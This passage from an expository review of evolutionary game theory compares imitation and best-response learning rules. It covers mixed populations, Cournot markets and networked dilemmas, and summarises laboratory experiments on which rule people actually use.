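Fu and Ramazi (2020), in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, study such fluctuations in well-mixed populations whose members have different payoffs. They prove that imitators in these populations always settle if all play coordination games or all play prisoner's dilemmas, so persistent fluctuations require some agents who want to differ from the majority. In an example with 100 agents and 35 initial cooperators, the order in which agents revised their strategies determined whether the population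 settled or kept fluctuating between 37 and 63 cooperators. On networks, imitators playing the prisoner's dilemma may never settle, as Nowak and May's changing patterns show.

### Large networks of people

If people copied successful neighbours as Nowak and May assumed, a fixed network should raise cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but most early experiments found no such effect. *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2010) had groups of 24 people contribute to projects that benefited their neighbours. It compared five networks, from separate cliques to a random network, and found no significant difference in average contributions. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments...* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed 400 people on square lattices, some fixed and others changing after every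 round, and found far less cooperation than spatial models predict.

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). They placed 625 people on a 25 × 25 lattice, where each had four neighbours, and another 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16. According to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which reanalyses the data, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks. The shape of the network therefore made little difference, and cooperation stayed well above the zero that myopic best response to the monetary payoffs predicts.

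Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argue that most earlier experiments used payoffs for which theory predicts no benefit. In models of imitation, a fixed network favours cooperation only if

b/c > k,

where b is the benefit to each neighbour, c is the cost per neighbour and k is the number of neighbours. In other words, what a single neighbour receives has to exceed the cooperator's total cost. Suri and Watts's experiment had a ratio equivalent to 2.67 and five neighbours per person, so it didn't meet the condition.

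Rand and colleagues tested the condition on rings. In a laboratory experiment with 109 students, each person had two neighbours and b/c was 6. Cooperation stayed high over 50 rounds when neighbours were fixed, but declined when positions changed every round. An online experiment with 1,163 people combined b/c values of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four or six neighbours, over 15 rounds. Cooperation stabilised where b/c was above k and kept falling elsewhere. In the stable groups, cooperators formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

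These experiments show that a fixed network can sustain cooperation, which is evidence against purely myopic best response. The large 2012 experiment is harder to explain, because its payoffs met a generalised version of the condition and cooperation still fell. Rand and colleagues reply that it included only one group on each network.

Cooperation when b/c > k could also have a cause other than imitation. Fixed neighbours can reward cooperation and retaliate against defection, which gives people who look ahead a reason to cooperate. Rand and colleagues object that partners were equally fixed in the treatments where cooperation declined. But people had to choose one action for all their neighbours, so they couldn't retaliate against a defector without hurting cooperators, which makes reciprocity harder to sustain with more neighbours. In simulations from *Reinforcement learning account of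 network reciprocity*, agents who adjust to their own past payoffs also cooperate more on a fixed ring than on a shuffled one when b/c is 6, but not when it is 2. Cooperation levels alone therefore can't show whether people copied their neighbours.

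## Populations that contain both rules

In most of the models so far, everyone follows the same rule. Real groups probably contain some people who copy and others who work out a best reply, and one person may do both at different times. In some games, a mixed population ends up at an outcome that neither rule would have led to on its own.

### A blend that reaches a third equilibrium

Golman blends the two copying rules compared earlier. With probability p, a revising agent uses the scaled version of imitation of success, which gives the replicator dynamic, and otherwise it uses imitate-the-best, which normally follows the path of best response. The mean dynamic is

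ẋᵢ = xᵢ[p(πᵢ − π̄)/(π_max − π_min) + (1 − p)(Iᵢ − x_b)],

where b is the best reply, and Iᵢ is 1 for the best reply and 0 for every other strategy.

Golman's game has five strategies, with payoffs that depend on a large number N. With N = 100 they are as follows.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Strategy 2 | 4.61 | 4.61 | −95.39 | −95.39 | 4.61 |
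| Strategy 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Strategy 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9901 | 0.99 |
| Strategy 5 | −10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 |

Strategy 5 is a very poor choice, and strategy 1 does well only against players who use strategy 5. Strategies 2, 3 and 4 are all strict equilibria. Strategy 2 does well if almost nobody plays 3 or 4. Strategy 4 is safe, and strategy 3 does slightly better than 4 once strategies 1, 2 and 5 have almost disappeared.

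Golman proves that as N grows, almost every starting state leads to strategy 2 under imitate-the-best, to strategy 3 under the replicator dynamic, and to strategy 4 under any blend of the two. Strategy 1 is usually the best reply at first. The table shows the shares when strategy 1 stops being the best reply, for N = 100 and equal starting shares.

| Rule | Strategy 1 | Strategies 2, 3 and 4 (each) | Strategy 5 | Next best reply | Final outcome |
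|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best | 94% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Equal blend | 73% | 8.5% | 1% | 4 | 4 |
| Replicator | 25% | 25% | 1% | 4 | 3 |

Under imitate-the-best, agents abandon strategies 3 and 4 as fast as they abandon strategy 5. By the time players of strategy 1 have nobody left to exploit, strategies 3 and 4 are rare enough for strategy 2 to take over. Under the replicator dynamic, strategy 5 does so badly that the other four all grow at its expense. Strategies 3 and 4 are then too common for strategy 2 to succeed, and strategy 3 keeps growing until it earns more than strategy 4. In the blend, enough agents still play strategies 3 and 4 to keep strategy 2 from taking over, and imitate-the-best then moves agents to strategy 4 before strategy 3 can overtake it.

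The theorem holds for any p strictly between 0 and 1, so even a tiny weight on the other rule changes the outcome if N is large enough. The required N depends on which rule has the tiny weight. Suppose agents nearly always use the replicator rule. Strategy 5 remains available after everyone has left it, so the range of payoffs in the formula stays near 10,000, and a payoff advantage of 1 changes a growth rate by only 0.0001. Imitate-the-best responds just as strongly to a small lead as to a large one. With a weight of 1%, its effect is about a hundred times as strong as the replicator rule's response to that advantage, which at N = 100 is enough to lead the population to strategy 4.

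The weight has to be much larger in the other direction, when agents mostly imitate the best. The replicator rule then matters only because it slows the decline of strategies 3 and 4. From equal shares with N = 100, it needs a weight of about 13% to keep strategy 2 from taking over. A weight of 1% would be enough only if N were around 10²⁴⁵, so this half of the result has little relevance to realistic payoffs.

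Golman also formulates a version in which each agent always uses just one of the two rules. It is harder to analyse, but in at least some games it leads to the same outcome as the blend.

### Mixed populations in coordination games

When mistakes are rare, best responders select the risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-strategy coordination game, while imitators who meet in random pairs can select the payoff-dominant one. Juang (2002) studied populations that contain both kinds of agent in *Rule Evolution and Equilibrium Selection*. If agents can't change rules, the proportions of the two rules determine which equilibrium the population selects when mistakes are rare.

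The earlier stag hunt with ten hunters shows how this can happen. Best responders switch to stag only when at least seven agents hunt it, whereas imitators switch if two agents hunt stag by mistake and happen to meet. In a group with seven imitators, those two mistakes can bring all seven to stag, and the best responders then follow. With only two imitators, at least five best responders have to hunt stag by mistake in the same period.

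| Best responders | Imitators | Mistakes needed to leave all-hare | Mistakes needed to leave all-stag | Selected equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 4 | hare |
| 8 | 2 | at least 5 | at most 4 | hare |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | stag |
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 3 | stag |

Juang finds that the efficient equilibrium prevails if agents can also switch to other rules in use, even if they choose among these rules regardless of how well each has done. In the ten-hunter example, everyone earns 2 when all hunt hare, so the number of imitators can rise to seven by chance, after which two mistakes are enough to leave that state. The mix of rules can also drift when all hunt stag, but leaving that state always takes at least three mistakes. The population can end up with either rule. If agents change rules only through random mutation, Juang shows only that the efficient equilibrium does at least as well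 as the risk-dominant one.

*Equilibrium Selection under Different Learning Modes in Supermodular Games* (Kaarboe and Tieman, 1999) also finds that mixed populations select the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In a supermodular game, each player wants to choose a higher action when others do, as in many coordination games with several levels of effort. The expected time to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium is fairly short even in large populations. But Kaarboe and Tieman assume that best responders can tell how their payoff compares with those available in the game, and that they experiment more when it is low. This makes low-payoff equilibria easier to leave, so the result isn't due to the mixture of rules alone.

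### Whether large mixed populations settle down

A small group of imitators can switch back and forth forever, as in the earlier hawk-dove example with five agents. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*, ask what happens to such fluctuations when the population is large and contains both rules. Their agents choose between two strategies, A and B, and revise one at a time in random order. Payoffs differ from agent to agent. The best responders are either conformists, who play A when its share is above their personal threshold, or nonconformists, who play A when its share is below theirs. Imitators copy whoever currently earns the most.

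In one example, people decide whether to stay enrolled for a free flu shot. Imitators make up 69% of the population, conformists 12%, and three groups of nonconformists 11%, 5% and 3%. Enrolment tends toward 28.6%. Below that level, the highest earner is someone who has enrolled, so imitators enrol. Above it, the highest earner is someone who hasn't, so imitators cancel. The smallest group of nonconformists also has its threshold at 28.6%.

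When total enrolment is 28.6%, all the conformists and the two larger groups of nonconformists enrol, and together they make up 28% of the population. The remaining 0.6% can be imitators, members of the smallest nonconformist group, or a mix of both. The payoffs don't determine the mix, so the population has a continuum of equilibria, all with the same total enrolment.

Among 100 people, enrolment can keep fluctuating around this level. The fluctuations are smaller in simulations with 200 and 400 people. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that, apart from exceptional coincidences among payoffs and group sizes, the mean dynamic converges to an equilibrium or a continuum of equilibria, and the fluctuations, as a share of the population, shrink to zero as the population grows. There may be several stable levels, each with its own basin of attraction. A conformist threshold can separate two of these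 basins, but it can't itself be a stable level, because conformists push the share away from it on either side.

*From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for populations made up only of imitators. The swings between 37 and 63 cooperators that Fu and Ramazi found among 100 imitators should therefore be a smaller share of the total in a larger population with the same composition.

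Aghaeeyan and Ramazi infer that large swings in real enrolment would probably have an outside cause, such as a change in infection rates or a supply problem. This inference depends on people revising one at a time. If many people respond to the same published figure at once, enrolment can overshoot, however large the population is.

### Imitators and best responders in the same market

In all these models except Juang's, nobody changes rules. Whether a mixture lasts depends on which rule does better when the two meet. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that one can treat firms as profit maximisers because competition drives out those that don't behave that way. Schipper (2005), in *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, set out to prove this conjecture and found the opposite. (The final version appeared in 2009.)

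Suppose that two firms in the earlier three-firm market copy the most profitable firm and the third plays a best response. The margin is 12 minus total output, so if each imitator produces q, the best responder produces 6 − q.

| Output of each imitator | Output of the best responder | Margin | Profit of each imitator | Profit of the best responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
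| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

No firm changes its output in any of these situations, because the imitators see nobody earning more than they do and the best responder is already playing its best reply. If the imitators produced 2 each, the best responder would produce 4 and earn 16 while they earned 8, so they would copy it and produce 4. The best responder would then cut back to 2. It can therefore earn more than the imitators only temporarily.

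The first row is the Nash equilibrium, and one mistake is enough to move the firms away from it. If an imitator produces 4, it again earns more than its rivals, so the second imitator copies it and the best responder cuts its output to 2. Schipper proves that if each additional unit costs more to produce than the one before, the Nash equilibrium is never the only long-run outcome. Imitators then earn strictly more than best responders on average in the long run.

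Schipper compares this outcome to Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a market in which one firm commits to a high output and another responds by producing less. The imitators don't plan to commit, but they have the same advantage because they never lower their output to copy a less profitable rival. More foresight wouldn't help the best responder much. When the imitators produce 4 each, it could match their profit by also producing 4, but then everyone would earn nothing, and it would lose its current profit of 4.

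Schipper argues that if firms occasionally reviewed their rules and kept the ones with the highest long-run profits, imitators would drive best responders out of the market. Yet once all three firms are imitators, rare mistakes lead them to the competitive output, as in Vega-Redondo's theorem, and they earn zero profit, whereas three best responders would earn 9 each. Imitation would therefore lose if firms compared whole markets instead of comparing themselves with rivals in the same market.

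### When firms can change their rule

Ding and colleagues model the change of rules explicitly and find that imitators don't always take over. Each firm chooses its output by imitation or best response, and from time to time it reconsiders which of the two to use. It tracks its average profit since it last reconsidered its rule, up to some maximum number of periods. Ding and colleagues assume two principles:

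- No-Birth: a firm can adopt only a rule that at least one firm is already using.
- Survival-of-the-Fittest: a firm that reconsiders has some chance of adopting the rule of any firm with the highest average profit.

These conditions are weak. A firm that always copies the rule with the best record satisfies them, but so does one that picks at random among the rules in use. Together the conditions imply that, without mistakes, all firms eventually use the same rule. If that rule is best response, they all produce the Nash output, and if it is imitation, they all produce the same output, which could be any amount.

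Firms also make rare mistakes, in which they choose an output or a rule at random. The main step in the argument is that a single mistaken choice of rule can turn a market of imitators at the competitive output into a market of best responders at the Nash output.

Suppose the three firms are imitators who have each produced 4 and earned nothing for ten periods. One switches to best response by mistake and cuts its output to 2. The margin rises to 2, so this firm earns 4 and the other two earn 8 each. But the best responder's record covers only this period, with a profit of 4, while the imitators have averaged 8/11, or about 0.7, over eleven periods. Best response looks more successful, so the imitators may adopt it. If they do, all three firms' outputs converge to 3 each.

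In this example, the imitators earned twice as much as the best responder in the only period when the two rules competed. The best responder's average is higher because it doesn't include the ten bad periods that came before. If the imitators kept their rule for more than ten further periods at these outputs, their average would rise above 4, and the best responder would have a reason to switch back.

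Ding and colleagues show that the same transition can happen without such a comparison. If the firm that switches rules keeps its old output for a while, all the records stay equal, and the other firms may adopt best response only because it ties for first place. Ties can also lead firms from best response to imitation. When three best responders produce 3 each, one that switches to imitation keeps producing 3 and earning 9, so the others may follow. One output mistake can then lead these imitators back to the competitive output.

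The outcomes that persist in the long run depend on how often firms make each kind of mistake. In an example from the paper, four firms sell at a price of 90 minus their total output, and each pays q²/2 to produce q units. Each firm produces 10 units under collusion, 15 at the Nash equilibrium and 18 at the competitive outcome.

| Rule mistakes | Long-run outcomes with best responders | Long-run outcomes with imitators |
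|---|---|---|
| Rarer than output mistakes | all produce 15 | all produce 18 |
| As frequent as output mistakes | all produce 15 | all produce the same whole number from 0 to 60 |

A single output mistake can move imitators from any other output to the competitive one. Only two outcomes are harder to leave. Best responders leave the Nash output for good only after a rule mistake, and imitators leave the competitive output only after a rule mistake or at least two output mistakes. If rule mistakes are rarer than output mistakes, the market therefore spends nearly all its time in these two outcomes. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, one mistake is enough to leave any outcome, so the market also keeps returning to every output that a chain of single mistakes can reach.

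Such a chain can even lead to collusion. In the three-firm market, suppose the firms are imitators producing 3 each, and one raises its output to 5.5 by mistake. The margin falls to 0.5. This firm earns 2.75 while the others earn 1.5, so they copy it, and all three then lose money. If one firm then cuts its output to 2, it loses 2 while the others lose 5.5, so they copy it and each firm earns the collusive profit of 12. With two firms, the range of long-run outputs is narrower and doesn't go below the Nash output.

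This analysis shows that imitation needn't drive out best response, but it doesn't show how much time a market spends under each rule. It also relies on mistakes being so rare that firms reconsider their rules many times between one mistake and the next. Schipper's argument assumes instead that outputs have settled, and profits reflect this, before any firm changes its rule. The less often firms reconsider, the less likely they are to do so while a new best responder's short record still looks good.

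Other assumptions about how rules spread lead to different conclusions. Ding and colleagues describe a model by Juang and Sabourian in which agents can choose from a very large set of rules and their mistakes depend on payoffs. That model selects the outcomes in which the worst-off player does as well as possible, which in a Cournot market means collusion. The result doesn't apply when best response and imitation are the only rules available.

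Costs can also determine which rule survives. In a 1980 model by John Conlisk, some agents pay a fixed cost to adapt to a changing environment, while others follow an out-of-date convention for free. These imitators benefit from avoiding the cost, whereas imitators in Schipper's market do better even when best response is free. Droste and colleagues studied a large population of firms that are paired at random and whose rules spread according to the previous period's profits. They found that outputs and the share of firms using each rule can keep fluctuating.

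### Competition between neighbours

In *Imitate or innovate*, Danku, Wang and Szolnoki (2018) simulated agents on a square lattice who each play with four neighbours. The payoffs are those of the earlier network games, where a defector gets T against a cooperator, who gets S. Every agent has both a strategy and a rule for changing it. Imitators tend to copy neighbours who earn more, and best responders tend to switch when the other strategy would pay more against their current neighbours. Agents can also copy a neighbour's rule without copying its strategy, and the more the neighbour out-earns them, the more likely they are to do so. The rules themselves therefore always spread by imitation.

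If neither rule carries a payoff penalty, best response wins in most snowdrift (hawk-dove) games. Best responders arrange themselves in a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors. At T = 1.9 and S = 0.8, the defectors in this pattern earn 7.6 and the cooperators earn 3.2, an average of 5.4, compared with 4 if everyone cooperated. Imitators can't maintain such a pattern, because a cooperator surrounded by successful defectors tends to copy them. Imitation wins mainly when T is close to 1, so that defecting against a cooperator brings little extra.

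In stag hunts, imitation is generally more successful, because it leads to full cooperation in some games where best responders would all defect. Danku and colleagues examine the border between imitating cooperators and best-responding defectors when T = 0.35 and S = −0.7. On a straight border, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 2.3, while a defector has one and earns 0.35. A best-responding defector won't switch to cooperation, since cooperating would earn it −1.1. But it may adopt its more successful neighbour's rule, and as an imitator it is then likely to copy that neighbour's strategy too. Imitating defectors therefore form a thin, temporary layer at the border as cooperation advances.

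A cost for best response helps imitation in snowdrift games, but the winning rule can switch more than once as T increases. With a cost of 0.1 and S = 0.8, imitation wins at T = 1.15, best response at 1.45, imitation again at 1.7 and best response again at 1.9. A higher T strengthens defectors but also reduces the number of imitating cooperators they can exploit, and these effects alternate in importance.

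In stag hunts, best response displaces imitation when the cost of imitation is high enough. With a cost of only 0.02, both rules and both strategies can survive together, for instance at T = 0.7 and S = −0.5, because they replace one another in a cycle. Imitating cooperators replace best-responding defectors, as described above. Best-responding cooperators then replace imitating cooperators because they avoid the cost of imitation. Best-responding defectors replace best-responding cooperators in turn, because defection is the risk-dominant strategy in this game.

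## Which rule people use in experiments

Many of the experiments described so far compare a group's behaviour with what each rule predicts. This evidence is indirect, because different rules can produce the same group outcome. A more direct method is to check which rule would have led to each choice a person made, but imitation and best response often lead to the same choice.

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010), groups of sixteen students played a prisoner's dilemma on a 4 × 4 grid whose opposite edges joined, so that everyone had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors earned €0.10 each. A defector who met a cooperator earned €0.40, and the cooperator got nothing. Defection pays €0.10 more against each neighbour, whether that neighbour cooperates or defects, so a myopic best responder always defects. An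 imitator who copies the highest earner in view defects only if that person has just defected.

Someone with k cooperating neighbours earns 0.3k by cooperating and 0.4 + 0.3k by defecting. A cooperator therefore earns more than a defector only if the cooperator has at least two more cooperating neighbours.

| What the player sees | Best response | Imitate-the-best |
|---|---|---|
| Only defectors | defect | defect |
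| Both, and a defector earns the most | defect | defect |
| Both, and a cooperator earns the most | defect | cooperate |
| Only cooperators | defect | cooperate |

Only choices in the last two rows can help distinguish the rules. Of the 5,760 decisions in the groups with fixed neighbours, 1,400 were in the first row and only 45 in the last. In most of the remaining decisions, the defectors in view earned more than the cooperators.

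A similar problem arises in coordination games once nearly everyone follows the same convention. Following it is then the best reply, the most common choice, the choice of the highest earners and what most people did last time, so a rule can fit a large share of choices even if nobody uses it.

### Best replies in coordination games

Experiments with coordination games report the highest shares of best-response choices. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, found that 96% of choices were myopic best responses, and that people deviated less often when deviating reduced their payoff more. Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, report the same share in another coordination game experiment.

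In the first of Mäs and Helbing's two studies, groups of 20 people sat on a virtual ring, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. In each of 150 rounds, they chose red or blue and earned one point for every neighbour who chose the same colour. Half the people also earned a bonus for choosing red, and the other half for choosing blue. Mäs and Helbing fitted a logit curve to the choices from both studies. On this curve, people choose the worse option about 18% of the time when it would earn them one point less, about 1% of the time when it would earn them three points less, and less than 0.1% of the time when it would earn them five points less.

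The high share of best responses is partly a result of the experiment's design. Mäs and Helbing wanted subjects to use best response, so they showed each subject the neighbours' choices but not their earnings. Subjects therefore couldn't copy the most successful neighbour. The experiment shows that people follow best response closely when they have the information for it and can't imitate success, but not which rule they would use if both were possible.

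Subjects could still have been copying the most common colour, because with a bonus of one point the best reply is almost the same as copying the majority. Subjects should then choose their preferred colour if at least two of their four neighbours chose it, and the other colour if not. With a bonus of three points, they should keep their preferred colour unless all four neighbours chose the other one. Everyone soon settled on a single colour in all three groups with the small bonus, while both colours persisted to the end in all three groups with the large bonus. People who copied the majority would have had no reason to react to the size of the bonus, so this difference is better evidence for best response than the 96% figure.

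In the same experiment, the remaining 4% can change the outcome. If everyone starts with their preferred colour, each person has two neighbours with each colour. Best responders who never made mistakes would then keep both colours forever, even with the small bonus. But two well-placed deviations can turn the whole ring one colour, as in the stag hunt on a ring.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found that 92% of choices were best responses. They observed twelve groups of 20 students for 200 periods. Each group had a larger and a smaller faction that preferred different conventions, and everyone played with everyone else in their group. Subjects again saw only how many people had chosen each action and their own earnings. After the first ten periods they had ten seconds per choice. Lim and Neary acknowledge that the time limit and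 the sparse feedback may have pushed subjects toward myopic best response.

### Mistakes that are not random

Models of rare mistakes usually assume that mistakes are independent. In Lim and Neary's experiment, people who had just deviated from the best reply did so again in the next period about half the time, whereas people who had just played the best reply deviated only 3% to 4% of the time. Deviations became less common over the 200 periods and came mostly from people who disliked the current convention. In the first of the three games, when the larger faction's favourite action was the best reply, the smaller faction deviated 21% of the time and the larger faction 2%. In a survey afterwards, some subjects said they had deviated to signal their unhappiness to others. Mäs and Nax, by contrast, found little evidence that deviations clustered in time, although some people deviated more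 than others.

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether people deviate less when they would lose more by it. Lim and Neary report that deviations depended on the payoff from the best reply but not on the payoff from deviating, and they conclude that logit choice doesn't describe their subjects. But these two effects are hard to separate in their game because, within each faction, whenever a given best reply pays more, deviating from it pays less. In the first game, a member of the larger faction who sees 10 of the 19 others choose the faction's favourite action earns 0.30 by joining them and 0.20 by deviating. If all 19 choose it, the payoffs are 0.57 and 0. So if people deviate less when the best reply pays more, the reason may be that they would lose more by deviating.

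Lim and Neary chose games in which different assumptions about mistakes predict different long-run conventions. In the table, "directed" mistakes are those people make only in favour of their own faction's preferred action.

| Sizes of the two factions | Uniform mistakes | Logit | Directed mistakes | Where the groups ended up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 9 | smaller faction's favourite | smaller | smaller | smaller |
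| 12 and 8 | larger faction's favourite | larger | smaller | larger |
| 15 and 5 | larger faction's favourite | smaller | smaller | larger |

Only the assumption of uniform mistakes gives the right prediction in all three games, although the subjects' mistakes were far from uniform. This success may be a coincidence. The predictions are for an unlimited horizon. In 200 periods, the groups moved between basins of attraction at least five times, and 27 times in one session.

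Best response doesn't fit every coordination experiment this well. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) conclude that their subjects did not use pure myopic best response. Their simulations matched the laboratory results only when the simulated agents used the rule the subjects had followed.

### Copying in a spatial dilemma

Traulsen and colleagues found that 62% of choices at the start of their experiment fit imitate-the-best. That is not much better than the 50% expected from someone choosing between two actions at random. In their model, people imitated in only 24% of the early decisions and chose at random in the other 76%, and half of those random choices fit the rule by chance.

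The share of choices that did not fit the imitation rule fell by about 4% per round, from 38% to roughly 15% after 25 rounds. But cooperation also declined, so more and more people saw only defectors, or defectors who earned more than the cooperators. In both situations, imitation and myopic best response lead to defection, so the improving fit is not evidence for imitation over best response.

When the two rules predict different choices, the results count against best response. Cooperators who saw only other cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time, whereas a best responder would always switch. Defectors who saw only other defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time, which neither rule can explain. Because the two rates are so close, people may have been experimenting in both situations, so even the cooperators' switches need not have been best responses. Such spontaneous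 changes are much more common than most models assume.

When people saw both strategies in use, they switched more often if the highest-earning neighbour using the other strategy was further ahead of them. On the fitted curve, they switch about 77% of the time when that neighbour is €1 ahead. A best responder would ignore this lead, because switching to defection raises a player's payoff by €0.40 whatever the neighbours earn.

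What looks like imitation may be a reaction to neighbours' defection. A cooperator earns little when few neighbours cooperate, so someone who stops cooperating because the neighbours have defected will switch more often when the payoff gap is large, even without looking at payoffs. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) describes most subjects in an earlier experiment as "moody conditional cooperators", whose choices depend on how many neighbours cooperated and on what they themselves did in the previous round. Most of the others defected more than 80% of the time, and a few cooperated more than 80% of the time.

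### Hiding the neighbours' earnings

If people copy their more successful neighbours, they should behave differently when they can't see what their neighbours earn. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested this with 144 people who played a prisoner's dilemma on 4 × 4 grids for 50 rounds. Players in five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, while players in the other four saw only the choices. A player earned 5 points from mutual cooperation and 6 from defecting against a cooperator, and two neighbours' earnings could differ by as much as 24 points.

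In the fitted model, earning ten points less relative to neighbours raised the odds of switching by about 90% when subjects could see their neighbours' earnings and by about 30% when they couldn't. The 30% increase can't come from copying success, because those subjects didn't know who was successful. The evidence for imitation is therefore the difference between the two increases. The smaller increase shows how much of the apparent imitation in such data can have another cause, such as conditional cooperation or dissatisfaction with one's own payoff.

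Grujić and Lenaerts accept that seeing a neighbour earn more might provoke an emotional reaction instead of a decision to copy. In their statistical tests, they treated each decision as a separate data point, although the sixteen people in each group influenced one another for 50 rounds. With only nine groups, the result is less certain than the very small reported p-values suggest.

An earlier experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel found no sign of this effect. They compared people who saw each neighbour's payoff with people who saw only the average payoffs of neighbouring cooperators and defectors. As Grujić and Lenaerts point out, both groups had enough information to copy the more successful strategy, so the comparison could not show whether they did.

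*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) takes a less direct approach, simulating conditional cooperators whose tendencies to cooperate change under one of several rules. Only reinforcement learning, in which people repeat actions that earned them high payoffs, reproduced all the experimental outcomes.

### What people look up

People's choices alone often aren't enough to identify the rule they use, but different rules also require different information. Kovářík, Mengel and Romero (2018), in *Learning in network games*, used this fact in an experiment with 442 students. In most treatments, networks of eight people played 20 rounds of a four-action game in which neighbours generally did best by choosing different actions. Subjects knew the payoff table, but in some treatments they had to pay a small fee for any information about earlier rounds.

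| Rule | What a player has to look up |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | own past payoffs |
| Myopic best response | neighbours' last actions |
| Imitation of success | neighbours' last actions and payoffs |
| Forward-looking play | last actions of neighbours and of their neighbours |

Forward-looking players assume that their neighbours are myopic best responders and reply to what those neighbours will do next.

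Kovářík and colleagues used people's choices and information requests to estimate what share of them used each rule. They then removed any rule whose supposed users almost never looked up the information it requires, and estimated the shares again. On a ring where everyone had two neighbours, the new shares were completely different.

| | Reinforcement | Imitation | Best response | Forward-looking |
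|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 25% | 55% | 20% | 0% |
| Second estimate | 18% | removed | 24% | 58% |
| Final estimate | 57% | removed | 43% | removed |

The statistical method classified 55% of subjects as imitators, but these subjects never looked up the information that imitation requires. The method grouped them together because they consistently didn't request it. In the treatments where subjects had to pay for information, they asked for their neighbours' payoffs only 8% to 12% of the time. Kovářík and colleagues found almost no evidence of imitation. Reinforcement learning and best response described most people's behaviour.

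The final shares are still rough because the method assigns everyone to one of the remaining rules. In the treatments where subjects knew the network from the start, those classified as best responders looked up their neighbours' actions in only 10% to 14% of periods, so this category probably includes many people who followed no clear rule. Even when they had the relevant information, best responders chose the best response only about half to two thirds of the time. This is well above the 25% expected from random choice among four actions, but far below the 92% to 96% found in coordination games with two actions.

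Subjects may have imitated little mainly because they knew the payoff table, so they did not need to learn from others which actions earned high payoffs. Two other features of the design may also have discouraged imitation, though neither explanation is fully convincing. An imitator had to pay for more information than a best responder did, but the fee was only 1 point per item, compared with payoffs of 10 to 70 points, and actions did not differ significantly in treatments where everyone received all the information for free. Copying a neighbour is also usually a bad idea when neighbours want to differ, but best response and reinforcement learning were still the most important rules in additional treatments with a coordination game, where neighbours want to match.

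### Differences between people and within one person

People also differ in what they want to know about others. In an experiment published in 2015, Pieter van den Berg, Lucas Molleman and Franz Weissing identified people who mainly looked at how successful others were and people who mainly looked at what most others did. They then put people of the same type together in groups that faced a social dilemma. The groups that focused on success cooperated considerably less, as one would expect if people copy high earners in a dilemma where defectors earn more than the cooperators they meet. The mix of learning rules in a group can therefore affect its outcome even if everyone faces the same payoffs.

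The rule people use depends partly on the situation. Kovářík and colleagues found that people with one neighbour used best response more often, while those with several neighbours more often used reinforcement learning, which doesn't require keeping track of others. Fewer than 15% of their subjects persistently requested the information for both kinds of rule.

One person can use more than one rule. Ding and colleagues cite work by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Alexander Ritschel (2021) on oligopoly experiments, which gives evidence that individuals use both imitation and more deliberate rules such as best response. If so, an estimate of "40% imitators" might mean that 40% of people always imitate, or that everyone imitates 40% of the time. The difference matters because a person who uses both rules can stop imitating when the situation changes.

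Experience can change which rule people use, as in the long oligopoly experiment by Friedman and colleagues, where people seem to have stopped copying the most profitable firm. Early rounds are therefore weak evidence of what experienced people do. In late rounds, it is hard to tell which rule people are using, because most rules lead to the same choice once a group has settled down.

Which rule people use probably depends most on what they know about payoffs. The clearest evidence that people imitate success comes from experiments where they see what others earn. In many oligopoly experiments, they also don't know how their own choices determine their profits. Best response predicts choices well when people know the payoff table and see what others did but not what they earned. According to Grujić and Lenaerts, people in an experiment by Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler imitated their direct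 competitors, and did so more strongly when the competitors were further ahead. But people sometimes respond to others' success even when they know the payoff table, as Grujić and Lenaerts's own subjects did.

### Designs that separate the rules

A prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of best response because the best reply never changes, so an experimenter can't see whether people adjust their choices to what others do. Coordination games are informative only until players settle on a convention. Cournot competition is a better test because when one firm expands, imitators expand too, while best responders cut back.

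In the earlier market with three firms, the margin is 12 minus total output. If a subject produces 3 while the two rivals produce 3 and 4, the margin is 2, so the subject and the first rival earn 6 each and the second rival earns 8.

| Rule | Subject's next output |
|---|---|
| Best response | 2.5 |
| Repeat the last choice | 3 |
| Match the rivals' average | 3.5 |
| Copy the most profitable firm | 4 |

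A single choice can therefore distinguish four rules if subjects can choose outputs in steps of one half. With only two outputs available, at least two of the rules would lead to the same choice.

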